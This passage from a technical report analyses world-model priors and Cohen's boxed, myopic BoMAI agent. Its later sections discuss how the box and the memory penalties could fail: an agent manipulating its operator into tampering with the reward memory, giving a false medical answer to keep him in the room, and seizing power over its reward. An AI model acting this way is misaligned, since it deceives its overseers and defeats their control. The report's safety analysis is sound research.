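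Google's other announcement that year is more directly relevant to S. One of its chips took less than five minutes to complete a sampling task that Google estimates would take a leading supercomputer 10^25 years, or about 2^168 steps at 10^18 steps per second. If the estimate is right, our universe already performs calculations that Schmidhuber thought would require too much computation. However, the estimate is based on known classical methods, which may improve, and nobody can directly check the output of the hardest circuits.

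Neither result broke a code. Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google, estimated in 2025 that factoring a 2,048-bit number would take less than a week and just under a million physical qubits, about ten thousand times as many as the 2024 memory had. The two results weaken Schmidhuber's broad prediction of 2003 but don't settle the narrower one about code-breaking.

Aaronson thinks the evidence for quantum mechanics is strong, and he has bet $100,000 that scalable quantum computing is compatible with the laws of physics. But in *Why Many-Worlds is not like Copernicanism*, he warns against inferring parallel worlds from existing experiments. A single experiment could remove those worlds from physics if it showed that interference fails in a larger system than anyone has tested. Until such a test is done, a program that drops the branches of large systems remains possible.

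In his thesis, *Limits on Efficient Computation in the Physical World*, Aaronson asks sceptics to describe a world that fits the existing evidence for quantum mechanics but where quantum computing is impossible. Schmidhuber's prior favours such a world without describing its laws. Schmidhuber can reply that he is asking physicists to find those laws, but until someone does, his prediction rests on the prior alone.

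If large quantum computers work, Schmidhuber could redefine S on a quantum machine. The new prior would no longer imply that quantum computers should fail, and it would remove most of the reason for assigning a higher probability to a universe with only one branch.

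## When a model that skips branches still predicts correctly

Unlike an astronomer, who can never check a program that deletes everything beyond her horizon, the agent in the corridor could check a pruned model by opening a door that leads to a skipped branch. Until it does, its observations support the pruned model and the full model equally, so whichever model the prior favoured remains more probable.

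### Why the odds never change

Suppose a full model F and a pruned model P give the same probability to every observation and reward that the agent receives, given the actions it takes. Bayes' rule multiplies each model's weight by these probabilities, so the odds between the models after n steps are

(prior weight of P / prior weight of F) × (P's probability for step 1 / F's probability for step 1) × … × (P's probability for step n / F's probability for step n).

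Every factor after the first equals 1. The odds after n steps are therefore the prior odds, however large n is.

The agent's policy doesn't affect this calculation. If the policy opens the left door with probability 0.7, both models' weights are multiplied by 0.7, and the factors cancel. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, note that the weights after the evidence don't depend on the policy, provided that the policy could have produced the actions in the history. The policy does determine which actions are in the history, and so which predictions the agent compares with the world.

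The two models' predictions have to agree almost exactly. If P gives every observation 99 per cent of the probability F gives it, the odds in P's favour halve every 69 steps, and a thousandfold lead disappears after about 690.

This result holds for any prior that fixes the weights in advance, such as M or a prior with time caps. Under S and S_Kt, the odds also shift towards the program whose running time grows more slowly, so the pruned model's lead can increase if pruning saves time along the agent's actual history.

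The result also applies to more than pruning. A model that puts a dragon behind the right door keeps its prior odds against F as long as the door stays shut, so the prior is the only reason to consider the dragon unlikely.

### What a pruned model has to get right

For an agent with a fixed policy, such as opening the left door every morning, a pruned model still predicts correctly if it is accurate for every action the agent takes. This includes actions taken by accident, at random to learn something, or under someone else's control. A model that prunes the right-hand door can predict the agent's usual behavior and still fail when the agent opens that door for one of these reasons.

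Most agents of interest plan with their model, so their policy isn't fixed. The model's predictions determine the agent's next action, and that action determines which prediction the agent checks. To keep predicting correctly, a pruned model must therefore also make the pruned branches look unattractive enough that the agent never enters them.

A commenter on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* told Cohen that, exploration aside, the relative weight of two models doesn't matter if they always agree on-policy. The commenter added that a bad model can still do harm if it agrees with the right one on-policy but predicts lower rewards off-policy.

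### Three levers

An agent pulls one of three levers in each round. Each lever always gives the same picture on a screen and the same reward.

| Lever | True reward | Full model | Pruned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Green | 0.9 | 0.9 | Blank screen, 0 |
| Blue | 0.2 | 0.2 | Blank screen, 0 |

Suppose the pruned model has 90 per cent of the weight because it is faster, and the full model has the other 10 per cent. An agent that plans with the MAP model uses the pruned one. The agent expects 0.6 from red and nothing from the others, so it pulls red and receives what it expected. Over a thousand rounds it collects 600 instead of 900, and no observation lowers the pruned model's weight.

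The model is equally wrong about green and blue, but only the error about green harms the agent. The agent can't tell from its history which error is harmless.

Now suppose the agent uses the mixture. It expects a reward of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.09 from green, which is less than the 0.6 it expects from red. If it cares only about the next reward, it will pull red unless the full model has more than two thirds of the weight.

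A mixture agent that plans further ahead also values what it would learn. If it tries green once and the screen shows a picture, it can pull green from then on. If the screen stays blank, it has lost one round and can go back to red. Over n rounds it expects

- 0.1 × 0.9n + 0.9 × 0.6(n − 1) = 0.63n − 0.54 from trying green first, and
- 0.6n from pulling red every time.

Trying green is better if n is more than 18. In general, n has to be more than twice the odds in favour of the pruned model. In the earlier time-cap example with β = 0.999, the lower cap gave a model 55 times the weight, so a mixture agent would need more than 110 rounds to make the trial worthwhile. If the pruned model had a 30-bit lead, the agent would need more than two billion rounds.

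The MAP agent doesn't make this calculation. It plans as if its one model were certainly true, so it places no value on information from green, however many rounds remain.

#### A model can prune the wrong lever

A different pruned model might predict blue correctly and return a blank screen for red and green. An agent that started with this model would pull blue forever and collect 0.2 a round. The model would be correct on-policy, so correct on-policy predictions don't show that the policy is good. The agent could keep using this model only if it had relied on it from the start, since a single earlier pull of the red lever would have refuted it.

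#### Why zero is a discouraging reward

The null output discourages the agent because zero is the lowest possible reward in this example. Suppose we subtract 1 from every real reward, so that red gives −0.4, green −0.1 and blue −0.8. A planner with a correct model would make the same choices as before, but a null output with zero reward now looks better than any real lever. The MAP agent therefore pulls green or blue at once and sees that its model is wrong.

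A harmless change in the reward scale thus determines whether a pruned model can survive. Cohen and colleagues use rewards between 0 and 1, so in their design a null output predicts the lowest possible reward.

### How many trials it takes

If the agent tries a pruned action, the result depends on what replaced the branch in the model. The pruned model in the example gives a blank screen a probability of one, so a single picture on the screen reduces the model's weight to zero, however large its lead was.

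A more plausible stand-in takes longer to fall behind the full model. Suppose an approximation of the green lever takes little compute but gives each actual picture a quarter of the probability that the full model gives it. The approximation then loses 2 bits per trial. If it started 30 bits ahead, which means its weight was about a billion times larger, the two models are tied after 15 trials and the full model leads after the sixteenth.

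How long 15 trials take depends on how often the agent explores. If it pulls green at random in one round out of a hundred, it needs about 1,500 rounds on average. If the chance of a trial in round i is 1/i, the expected number of trials reaches 15 only after about 1.8 million rounds. If the chance is 1/i^2, the agent can expect fewer than two trials in its lifetime, so the approximation will probably never lose its lead.

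After a trial refutes a null output, a new pruned model can still return that output in every other round. Suppose the agent first pulls green in round 1,000. The new model could treat that round as an exception and return a blank screen for green in all the others. Writing the number 1,000 takes about 10 bits, and the program also has to produce the picture for that round. Each further trial adds another exception, so at about 10 bits each, a 30-bit lead would be gone after about three trials. A model with a time cap can't make exceptions this way, because producing even one correct picture requires a cap high enough to simulate the green lever, and the same cap is then enough in every later round.

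### A blank screen for ever

The mixture agent was willing to try green because it would lose only one round if the screen went blank. If the pruned model instead returns null outputs forever after the first pull of green, as a program that stops at that point does, then trying green is worth 0.1 × 0.9n = 0.09n, while red is worth 0.6n. The agent never tries green, however many rounds it has left, unless the full model has more than two thirds of the weight.

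The same goes for an agent that plans one episode at a time if the null outputs last until the end of the episode. Such an agent doesn't care that the next episode would start afresh.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, use a permanent punishment of this kind against AIXI, Hutter's uncomputable agent. For any computable policy, they construct an environment that behaves exactly like AIXI's original mixture while the agent follows the policy. From the first deviation on, the environment returns only empty observations and zero reward. In this report's terms, it is a model that prunes every off-policy branch and replaces it with a null output.

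They then build a new prior, which they call dogmatic, by giving this environment a weight of 1/2 and the original mixture a weight of ε/2. Both predict the same observations while the agent follows the policy, so their shares of the total weight stay at 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε). If the agent deviates, only the original mixture gives any reward afterwards. With rewards between 0 and 1, deviating is therefore worth at most ε/(1 + ε) on average. If following the policy is worth more than ε, AIXI follows it.

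With ε = 0.01, the punishing environment has 99 per cent of the weight, and AIXI sticks to any policy from which it expects an average reward above 0.01. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent earns 1 for every bit it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing at random. When choosing between slot machines, AIXI can stay for ever with any machine that pays something on average.

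AIXI still learns to predict the consequences of its own actions under such a prior, and its estimate of its policy's value converges to the true value. But it may not learn the value of actions it doesn't take.

Not every agent is vulnerable. If AIXI maximizes only the next reward, it succeeds at predicting bits, because later punishment doesn't affect its choices. Leike and Hutter also make an exception for a class of worlds where no mistake is permanent, provided the agent plans further and further ahead as time passes.

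#### Does a speed prior produce dogma?

Leike and Hutter get their prior by choosing a bad reference machine, and they recommend treating such machines as unnatural. On an ordinary machine, describing the bad one takes at least enough code to state the policy in question, unless the policy is simple. A speed prior could favour pruned models without a badly chosen reference machine, because null outputs are quick to compute.

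But the punishing environment isn't fast, because it imitates the whole universal mixture, which no program can compute exactly. A version of the proof in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) is closer to pruning. It pairs every environment with a twin that behaves the same way on the chosen policy but gives zero reward after any deviation, and it gives the twin much more weight than the original. A speed prior would also favor the twin wherever the computing time saved outweighs the penalty for the extra code. A full model that waits for each action before computing its consequences leaves the twin almost no time to save, so the danger comes mainly from priors that penalize unused capacity, as a time cap does. Even a time cap doesn't protect a chosen policy the way a dogmatic prior does, because it also cuts off slow branches that the policy enters.

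#### Adding exploration

As a remedy, Leike and Hutter discuss making the agent explore more than its own expected reward would justify. An agent called BayesExp does this, and with any reference machine, its average reward approaches the best achievable from wherever its history has led. However, BayesExp sometimes takes actions that it expects to lose it a great deal of reward or to be extremely dangerous. The guarantee also doesn't ensure high reward, because an agent can meet it by entering a trap where every policy does equally badly.

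*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) names Thompson sampling as another remedy. The agent draws one model at random, according to the current weights, and follows that model's best plan for a while. In the lever example, each draw has a 10 per cent chance of picking the full model, so the agent tries green after ten draws on average. The possibility of a permanent blank doesn't stop it, because the full model doesn't predict one. But if the pruned model had a 30-bit lead, the agent would need about a billion draws.

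### False hopes and false fears

Economists have studied the same problem in games. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) defines an equilibrium in which each player does what is best given her beliefs about how the others play. Those beliefs are correct along the path of play but may be false about what would happen off it. If everyone keeps playing this way, nobody observes anything that contradicts her beliefs.

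A planner whose pruned model is correct on-policy is in the same position as a player in a self-confirming equilibrium. Its plan is the best one according to its model, and its observations match the model's predictions. In a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, each player's strategy is best against what the others would really do. Levine and Fudenberg claimed that, under certain further conditions on beliefs, a self-confirming equilibrium must lead to the same outcome as some Nash equilibrium. *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium* (Kamada, 2010) disproved this with a counterexample. So even under those conditions, false beliefs about situations that never arise can change the outcome.

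Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, show that it matters whether the false belief is too optimistic or too pessimistic. In their example of optimism, a dictator takes one unit of a peasant's harvest in peacetime and all four in wartime. War comes half the time, so the dictator collects 2.5 units on average and the peasant keeps 1.5. An econometrician notices that high taxes have always brought in four units and recommends them for every year. The peasant can get one unit by eating his seed corn, so he stops planting. Revenue then falls to zero, which shows that the advice was wrong.

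In the pessimistic example, an international agency believes countries must grant monopolies to foreign investors. Now and then one of the two countries refuses, and all the investment goes to the other. The agency's data suggest that a country's welfare is 3.3 with a monopoly and zero without one. If neither country granted a monopoly, the investor would still invest in both, and welfare would be 4 in each. The agency never learns this because the two countries never refuse at the same time.

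The agency has seen countries refuse, and it correctly predicts what follows a single refusal. It is wrong only about a combination of actions that has never occurred. A world model could easily make the same mistake. It can correctly predict what follows each unusual action on its own and still prune what follows when the agent takes two of them together.

Fudenberg and Levine (2006) argue in *Superstition and Rational Learning* that patient players experiment enough to correct false beliefs about what happens one step off the path of play, but that errors two or more steps away can last. Their example is the Code of Hammurabi, which settled some accusations by whether the accused survived in a river. A false belief about the river can last a long time if the law deters most people from acts that would lead to such a trial.

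A pruned model can make an agent miss a good branch in the same way. Suppose the green lever opens a passage where the first room gives a reward of 0.2 and every later room gives 0.9. If the model computes the first room and prunes the rest, an agent that looks inside once receives the predicted 0.2. It expects no reward in the later rooms, so it goes back to the red lever without testing the part of the model that is wrong.

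Random exploration handles this poorly. An agent that chooses randomly in one step out of a hundred takes two exploratory steps in a row at most once in 10,000 attempts, and five in a row at most once in ten billion. Cohen and colleagues say that random exploration sometimes works in worlds whose rules stay the same but fails in general.

### Models that learn only what planning needs

Some learned models leave things out by design. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the model inside the game-playing program MuZero as "value-equivalent". It is trained to predict rewards, values and improved policies, not to reconstruct observations. Value equivalence is defined for a particular set of policies, so a pruned model can be value-equivalent for the policy in use and for no other. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested MuZero's model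 in two simple control tasks and the Atari game Breakout. In states that MuZero reached, the study ranked all possible sequences of four or eight actions by how likely MuZero was to choose them. The less likely a sequence was, the larger the error in its predicted reward. Planning with the learned model failed completely in Breakout and in one of the control tasks, Lunar Lander, when the search gave no preference to the actions MuZero already favoured. MuZero's normal search has that preference, which keeps it where the model is more accurate. These errors come from a lack of training data, not from a penalty on running time. Even on-policy, the model's errors grew as it predicted further ahead.

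### What a human mentor's exploration guarantees

The agent designed by Cohen and colleagues works in episodes. At the start of each one, it either plans with its MAP model or hands control to a human mentor. Because the mentor then chooses every action until the episode ends, exploration can reach branches many steps away from the agent's usual path.

The agent decides whether to hand control to the mentor by estimating how much it would learn. It keeps weights over world models and over hypotheses about how the mentor behaves. For each possible course of a mentor-controlled episode, it calculates how much these weights would change, measured as relative entropy, and averages the results. The probability of handing over control is this average multiplied by a constant η, capped at one.

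The expected gain depends on the whole mixture, even though the agent plans with a single model. In the lever example, suppose the agent knows that the mentor will pull green in a one-round episode. The result would show which model is right, so the expected gain is 0.47 bits, and with η = 1 the agent hands over control about half the time. If the mentor pulls green in only one episode out of a hundred, the gain falls to 0.0047 bits. The agent then hands over control about once in 213 episodes, and it takes about 21,000 episodes on average before anyone pulls green. If the pruned model has a 30-bit lead and the mentor always pulls green, the first green pull comes after about 34 million episodes on average.

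Cohen and colleagues first prove that exploration dies out. The agent starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it can gain only a finite amount of information. From this they derive that the squares of the exploration probabilities have a finite expected sum, which is at most

η × (entropy of the prior) / (prior weight of the true world × prior weight of the mentor's true policy).

With η = 1, an entropy of 20 bits and a combined weight of 2^(−20) for the truth, the limit is about 21 million. This still allows about two billion episodes, each with a 10 per cent chance of exploration, so the theorem gives little idea of when the mentor will no longer be needed.

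#### Predictions about the agent's own plan

According to one prediction theorem, as the number of episodes grows, the MAP model's probabilities for the next episode under the agent's own plan approach the true probabilities, with probability one.

The proof treats the record of actions, observations and rewards as one sequence. An outside observer who knows how the agent makes decisions could predict this sequence with the same weights as the agent. Hutter had already proved that a MAP forecaster's predictions converge to the truth if the true source has a positive prior weight. Since exploration becomes rare, predictions that converge for the whole record also converge for the agent's own plan.

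The theorem assumes that the agent's models include the true world with positive weight, so its proof works for a prior that penalizes a fixed limit but not for S or S_Kt.

A pruned model can satisfy this theorem indefinitely, because the theorem requires correct predictions only for the plan the agent follows. In the lever example, the pruned model predicts correctly for red.

#### Predictions about the mentor's actions

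By the on-human-policy theorem, the MAP model's predictions also become correct for an episode in which the mentor chooses the actions, even though the mentor controls fewer and fewer episodes. The theorem therefore covers some actions that the agent itself doesn't take.

Suppose the theorem were false, so that the MAP model's probability for some mentor-controlled episode kept being off by at least 0.1. The true world and the true mentor policy keep at least some fixed share of the weight, so the mixture's probability for such an episode stays above some positive limit. If the episode occurred, the weights would change noticeably. The agent would therefore always expect to learn at least some fixed amount from the mentor, and its chance of exploring couldn't fall to zero, which contradicts the proof that it does.

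The fixed amount can be tiny. If the truth's share of the weight never falls below 0.1 and the error is 0.1, the formula in the proof guarantees a gain of only about 1.3 × 10^(−7). With η = 1, that is one exploratory episode in about 7.6 million. The agent can't calculate this limit because it doesn't know how much weight it gives to the truth, so it can't tell from a low expected gain how accurate its predictions are.

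Together, the two theorems imply that if the agent earns less than the mentor, the gap shrinks to zero over time. The agent picks the plan with the highest predicted reward, so its model never predicts more for the mentor's policy than for the agent's own, and both predictions approach the true rewards.

For the levers, the guarantee depends on what the mentor does. If the mentor pulls green with some fixed probability, however small, the agent can't keep using a model that prunes green. If the mentor pulls only red, the agent can keep using such a model forever, and it earns 0.6 a round, as much as its mentor. The theorems don't cover a branch that neither the agent nor the mentor enters.

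Some branches are better left unexplored, though. In the discussion of his post, Cohen said he had considered agents that explore out of their own curiosity and found them unsafe. Such an agent would have to try even killing everyone to check whether that gets more reward. A sensible mentor never does that, so the agent's predictions about it remain untested, and a pruned model may predict anything for that branch.

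## The dispute over a boxed agent's world model

Michael Cohen's agent may never learn what follows from actions that neither it nor its mentor takes. In his 2019 post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen argued that penalizing world models for running time would keep one dangerous error out of the agent's predictions about such actions, because a model that makes the error has to simulate more than a correct one. Several commenters found problems with this argument. One described a bad model that skips computation and so might run faster than the correct one.

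### A sealed room

Cohen and colleagues call the agent BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It acts by displaying text on a screen. The operator reads the text, types a reply and enters a reward between 0 and 1. He can leave at any time by pressing a button, which ends the episode before the door opens. BoMAI gets an empty text and a reward of zero for every remaining step.

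BoMAI maximizes only the current episode's reward. An agent that maximized reward over a long future would have a reason to seize control of whatever supplies the reward, if necessary by overpowering the people who could stop it. BoMAI can't affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then the operator has entered all the rewards for the episode, so power outside the room can't increase the reward it maximizes.

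Cohen and colleagues sketch the room as a glass cell inside two concrete shells, with near-vacuums between the layers. A rise in pressure would erase the computer's memory and blow up the installation. The operator would type by blocking laser beams. They think a nation or a large company could afford to build it.

The rule about the door can distort BoMAI's answers. Wei Dai, a commenter, imagined an operator who describes his symptoms and asks whether he needs emergency treatment. BoMAI would get more reward by answering no, because a yes would make him leave the room, which would end the rewards. Cohen accepted the example.

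### Where the reward comes from

The argument for the design depends on what actually determines the reward, but BoMAI acts on its world model's predictions. Because the computer stores each reward in a memory cell, two models can fit the same history. In the operator model, the reward is the number the operator types, while in the memory model it is the number the cell holds after the operator has left the room.

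| Course of events | Reward in the operator model | Reward in the memory model |
|---|---|---|
| The operator types 0.6 and nobody touches the cell | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The operator types 0.6, leaves and starts a process that sets the cell to 1 | 0.6 | 1 |

As long as nobody has tampered with the cell, both models have predicted every reward correctly. Their relative odds are therefore unchanged from the prior, as they would be for any two models that agree on-policy.

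The memory model is dangerous because it predicts a high reward for tampering off-policy, so an agent that plans with it has a reason to trick the operator into arranging the tampering. A pruned model with null outputs instead makes an agent avoid branches that might be good. Cohen said it took him months to notice the memory model.

### Whether experience would be enough

Paul Christiano asked why Cohen needed a special prior to deal with the memory model. BoMAI can act on the incentive to tamper only if the two models make different predictions about what actually happens. Each time their predictions differ, the wrong model loses weight, so this can happen only finitely often. After some episode BoMAI never tampers again, whatever the odds between the models.

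Cohen replied that he wanted a proof that didn't rely on dangerous behaviour along the way. BoMAI might learn not to tamper by tampering under Christiano's argument, but Cohen wanted its predictions about tampering to become correct without anyone testing them. Christiano answered that this goal was stronger than what Cohen's theorem established, and that many things besides the computer's memory could cause similar problems.

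Christiano was right about the theorem, which guarantees only that BoMAI becomes safe after some unknown episode. But he assumes that tampering is evidence against the memory model. If BoMAI learns from the number in the cell, successful tampering puts a 1 into its history, just as the memory model predicted, so experience would confirm the dangerous model. Cohen and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that nobody has tampered with the computer.

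Cohen also considered letting the mentor control every episode until BoMAI was safe. The mentor would then be in control while the prior and the evidence ruled out the memory model. But BoMAI would still have to learn the consequences of its own plans after taking control, because it gathers that evidence only then.

### The Useless Computation Assumption

In the first version of the design, the operator left through an antechamber that could erase his memory of the episode. A random action determined whether he forgot, and a world model could read this action only after outputting the episode's rewards.

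The operator model can output the last reward as soon as the operator types it. It then reads the random action and simulates what follows, with an operator who either remembers the episode or doesn't. The memory model must output the same reward before it reads the random action, but the reward depends on what happens outside the room afterwards, so it has to simulate the outside world without information on whether the operator has forgotten the episode. If it simulates a world where he remembers and he turns out to have forgotten, it has to start again.

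Cohen's Useless Computation Assumption is, in effect, that some of the discarded simulation is wasted, so the memory model takes longer than the operator model. A time penalty then lowers the memory model's weight. If both models have the same time limit, the memory model may run out of steps and make wrong predictions that the evidence can refute.

Suppose the operator model takes a million steps per episode and the discarded simulation adds 100,000. Under the geometric penalty with β = 0.999, these extra steps add 144 bits to the memory model's penalty, so it can have more weight than the operator model only if its program is more than 144 bits shorter. Under S_Kt, running 10 per cent longer adds only 0.14 bits, which almost any difference in program length would outweigh. Cohen's argument therefore needs a prior that penalises each extra step, not just the ratio of running times.

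In this argument, skipping computation makes BoMAI safer because the faster model does not simulate events outside the room until they are needed.

### Honest answers for some actions, blanks for the rest

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, described a model that skips computation in a less desirable way. It correctly predicts the result of any answer the human mentor might give. It also correctly predicts the reward for one other answer, which it promotes and which must earn at least as much as the mentor's best answer. For all remaining answers, it immediately returns a blank observation and zero reward.

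| Answer BoMAI could give | True reward | Prediction of Shah's model |
|---|---|---|
| The mentor's best answer | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The best possible answer | 0.9 | Blank, 0 |
| The promoted answer | 0.7 | 0.7 |

BoMAI gives the promoted answer and earns 0.7, as predicted. The model also correctly predicts everything the mentor does, so no observation contradicts it. Shah thought it could plausibly remain the MAP model forever. He worried about programs containing a reasoner with its own goals, which could use the choice of answer to influence the outside world. He also suggested that the blanks might make such a model faster than the operator model, which must correctly predict the results of all actions.

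Cohen's reply, that the prior counts only on-policy computation, succeeds. Along BoMAI's actual history, Shah's model has to simulate as much as the operator model does, and it must also work out which answer to promote. If this extra work takes 50,000 steps, the model's penalty is 72 bits at β = 0.999. Leaving branches blank saves time only when BoMAI's planner evaluates answers that BoMAI won't give, and Cohen's prior doesn't count that computation.

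Cohen's time cap can still produce null outputs, but it doesn't select answers by their effects outside the room. It may reduce BoMAI's reward without steering it towards any particular outcome.

Cohen also asked how Shah's model would choose the answer to promote. If the choice depends on effects outside the room, the model has to simulate those effects, and the Useless Computation Assumption excludes it along with the memory model. If the choice doesn't depend on outside effects, the model is harmless in Cohen's sense, because it gives BoMAI no reason to bring about anything outside. Shah thought this argument might not apply to his model because its predicted rewards are always correct or zero, but he withdrew the point after reading Cohen's explanation.

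The argument about how the model chooses is weaker than the one about on-policy computation, because it relies on the disputed assumption. A program could also follow a crude fixed rule, such as promoting answers that recommend a certain company, without simulating anything outside the box. The program would count as harmless even if the rule had bad effects. But the prior does not favour harmful rules over harmless ones of equal length and speed, unless a reasoner inside the program picks the rule for its effects.

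### Reusing the discarded simulation

Joe Collman questioned whether the memory model's extra work would be useless. Predicting what the operator types requires representing how he thinks, and one way to do this is to simulate what he does after leaving the room. That simulation could help predict what he types even if the simulated future never happens.

Cohen conceded that the discarded simulation might be partly useful. His argument only required that it not be perfectly useful, meaning that some shorter computation could produce the same result. He wanted to prove this from a lemma that the quickest way to simulate one course of events never includes simulating an alternative one, but he couldn't work out how to formalize it.

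Collman doubted that such a lemma could be true in general. He imagined a fractal world in which every detail of one possible course of events reappears later within the other. For example, suppose the operator forgets the episode, and someone later builds an exact working replica of the world in which he remembers it. A model that has already simulated that world by mistake can reuse the result for the replica, so it wastes at most a few steps of bookkeeping. Collman concluded that Cohen would need more specific assumptions, such as ones about physics.

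This example disproves the lemma but not Cohen's assumption, which only has to hold in our world. Collman agreed that a discarded simulation wouldn't be perfectly useful in practice.

David Krueger, who won one of the prizes, raised a more realistic form of the objection. When an operator decides what to type, they think about what will happen after the episode, so a model needs some account of that future to predict their typing. An exact model can simulate the operator's brain and read the operator's expectations from it. But an approximate model may be simpler if it simulates the future directly instead of the operator's thoughts about it.

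Cohen accepted that an approximate memory model could reuse the operator's expectations as its own forecast, and would then lose little by following the wrong course of events. But Cohen expected some of the model's computation to be wasted, because the operator doesn't think about everything outside the room that affects later episodes.

The amount of waste the argument requires depends on β. If the memory model could reuse 99.9 per cent of the 100,000 extra steps, it would waste only 100. At β = 0.999 the penalty for those 100 steps is 0.14 bits, so a memory model with a program one bit shorter would have more weight than the operator model. At β = 0.5 the penalty would be 100 bits. But the penalty for the operator model's own million steps would then be a million bits, compared with 1,443 at β = 0.999, and BoMAI would need far more evidence before adopting that model. Cohen's reply therefore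 works for a theorem that allows any β above zero, but offers little reassurance about an agent that has to learn in a reasonable time.

### Answers prepared in advance

Christiano's objection about stored answers was more serious. The first version of the prior didn't penalize the time a program took to write a table of correct answers into a model's description.

The memory model could use such a table too. The program that writes the table would simulate the outside world in advance, including both possible results of the random action. During the episode, the memory model would only look up its answers, just as the operator model would. The extra simulation would no longer put it at a disadvantage, so the choice between the two models would depend on program length.

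Cohen awarded Christiano $90 for the objection. He estimated the chance that programs containing reasoners with their own goals would dominate his prior at one in five, which he considered very high. In May 2019 he changed the prior to penalize the number of internal states in the Turing machine instead of the length of the shortest program that describes it. A short program can describe a machine with an enormous table, but the machine still needs enough states to hold the table.

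Using this measure closed one loophole but brought back the problem that had led Cohen to reject it earlier in the discussion. A universal machine can have very few states and read a program from its random input. As a world model, it behaves like a mixture of all programs, which defeats the purpose of choosing a single MAP model.

Dai also argued that β is hard to choose. If it is too close to 1, dangerous models may have the most weight, but if it is too small, BoMAI keeps using models too crude to be useful. Finding the right value by trial and error could also be dangerous.

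Cohen suggested starting with a small β and, once BoMAI had enough data, excluding all models that use fewer than s steps per episode. He would then raise s gradually until BoMAI performed as well as a human. This minimum would also exclude the lowest time caps and so prevent some of the pruning they cause. But the method works only if dangerous models take longer than the corresponding harmless ones by at least some fixed factor. Each increase in s must be smaller than that factor, or it could exclude a harmless model and leave its dangerous counterpart.

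### Charging for memory instead of time

The version Cohen and colleagues published in 2020 replaced the time penalty with a memory penalty and no longer needed the antechamber or the Useless Computation Assumption. In a 2021 journal version, they place the new prior in the tradition of those by Schmidhuber and by Filan and colleagues, but say that their own safety result requires a limit on memory.

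Each world model is now a Turing machine with two work tapes, one unlimited and one with only ℓ cells. The machine alternates between two phases.

- Between episodes, it can use the unlimited tape for as long as it likes, but it can't output anything.
- When it reads the first action of an episode, the head on the unlimited tape stops moving. Until the episode ends, the machine can work only on the tape with ℓ cells, and it must output all the episode's observations and rewards.

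The prior multiplies the machine's weight by β^ℓ and ignores running time.

The operator model can postpone its update of the outside world, so it needs only enough cells to simulate the room. The memory model can't postpone the update, because during the episode it must output a reward that depends on later events outside. If the room needs 10,000 cells and the outside world a million, the memory model needs 990,000 extra cells, which add a penalty of 1,429 bits at β = 0.999.

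This design answers the reuse objection better than Cohen's replies did. Under a time penalty, the memory model could make up for the time spent on a simulation by using the result later, but later use doesn't reduce the number of memory cells that the simulation needed during the episode, which is what a memory penalty counts. The model can erase the room after simulating the operator's departure and use those cells for the outside world, but this helps little if the outside world needs many more cells than the room.

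The new prior also penalizes a stored table, because the table takes up tape cells during the episode. But a machine can also store information in its internal states. The prior's weight depends on the machine too, and Cohen and colleagues don't specify how.

### What Theorem 5 proves

Cohen and colleagues call a world model benign if its predicted reward always matches some real quantity that doesn't depend on outside events caused by the agent's actions in that episode. The operator model is benign because its reward matches the number the operator types, but the memory model isn't, because the number in the memory cell can depend on what BoMAI gets the operator to do outside.

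The Space Requirements Assumption, which replaces the Useless Computation Assumption, is that any model that is accurate enough on-policy but not benign needs more memory during an episode than the true model. A model is accurate enough if the probability it assigns to any future event under the agent's policy differs from the true probability by at most some small ε.

The proof of Theorem 5 combines this assumption with two results. The MAP model eventually becomes accurate on-policy, and with a small enough β, it very likely eventually never needs more memory than the true model. An accurate model that wasn't benign would need more, so the MAP model must be benign. The theorem states that the probability that the MAP model is benign from some episode onwards approaches one as β approaches zero.

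The proof also indicates how small β has to be. If the true model has 100 times the combined prior weight of all models with more memory, the chance that one of those larger models keeps returning as the MAP model is at most 1 per cent. Suppose the true model's machine has a share of 2^(−1000) among all machines, whatever the value of ℓ. To guarantee that ratio, β must be about 2^(−1007), so each memory cell adds a penalty of 1,007 bits. The penalty for a true model that needs 10,000 cells would be about ten million bits, and simulating a real room with a person in it would take far more cells. BoMAI would rely on smaller and cruder models until the evidence outweighed the penalty.

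The theorem doesn't cover this early period. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would soon learn that opening the door ends its rewards, especially if the mentor demonstrated it. They expect this to happen long before BoMAI knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. This is plausible, but a model can include that fact about the door and still predict that the number in the memory cell will change later.

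The Space Requirements Assumption also has a technical gap, because it counts only the cells on the limited tape, although doubling the number of a machine's internal states lets it store one more bit. With enough states, a machine could simulate the outside world on a tape no longer than the true model's, as long as the simulation needs only finite memory, and the assumption would then be false as stated. Adding the logarithm of the number of states to ℓ would probably fix this.

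The definition of a benign model also allows some dangerous shortcuts. For example, a model could predict the number the operator types, except that it predicts a reward of 1 if he promises to change the memory cell after leaving. The model counts as benign because he makes the promise inside the room. An agent that planned with this model would try to obtain the promise, and the operator might keep it. The model replaces the simulation of the outside world with a simple rule. This rule makes the program longer, which lowers its weight, but it needs hardly any extra memory, so the memory penalty does almost nothing to exclude the model.

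Dai had already objected to the word "benign" because BoMAI might still manipulate the operator to get a higher reward. The paper's title now calls the agent "unambitious", a word that Cohen said described what he had formally shown.

### Evidence from simple control tasks

Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence that larger environments require models with more memory. They used the September 2019 leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a collection of test tasks for learning agents. For each task, they considered the neural networks that performed above the median and picked the one whose widest hidden layer was smallest. They measured memory by the width of that layer and the environment's size by the number of variables that describe the task's state. They left out tasks where the agent sees raw pixels.

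| Variables in the task's state | Width of the smallest network for each task |
|---|---|
| 2 | 20 |
| 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 24 |
| 6 | 64 |
| 8 | 64, 128 |
| 11 | 64, 110 |
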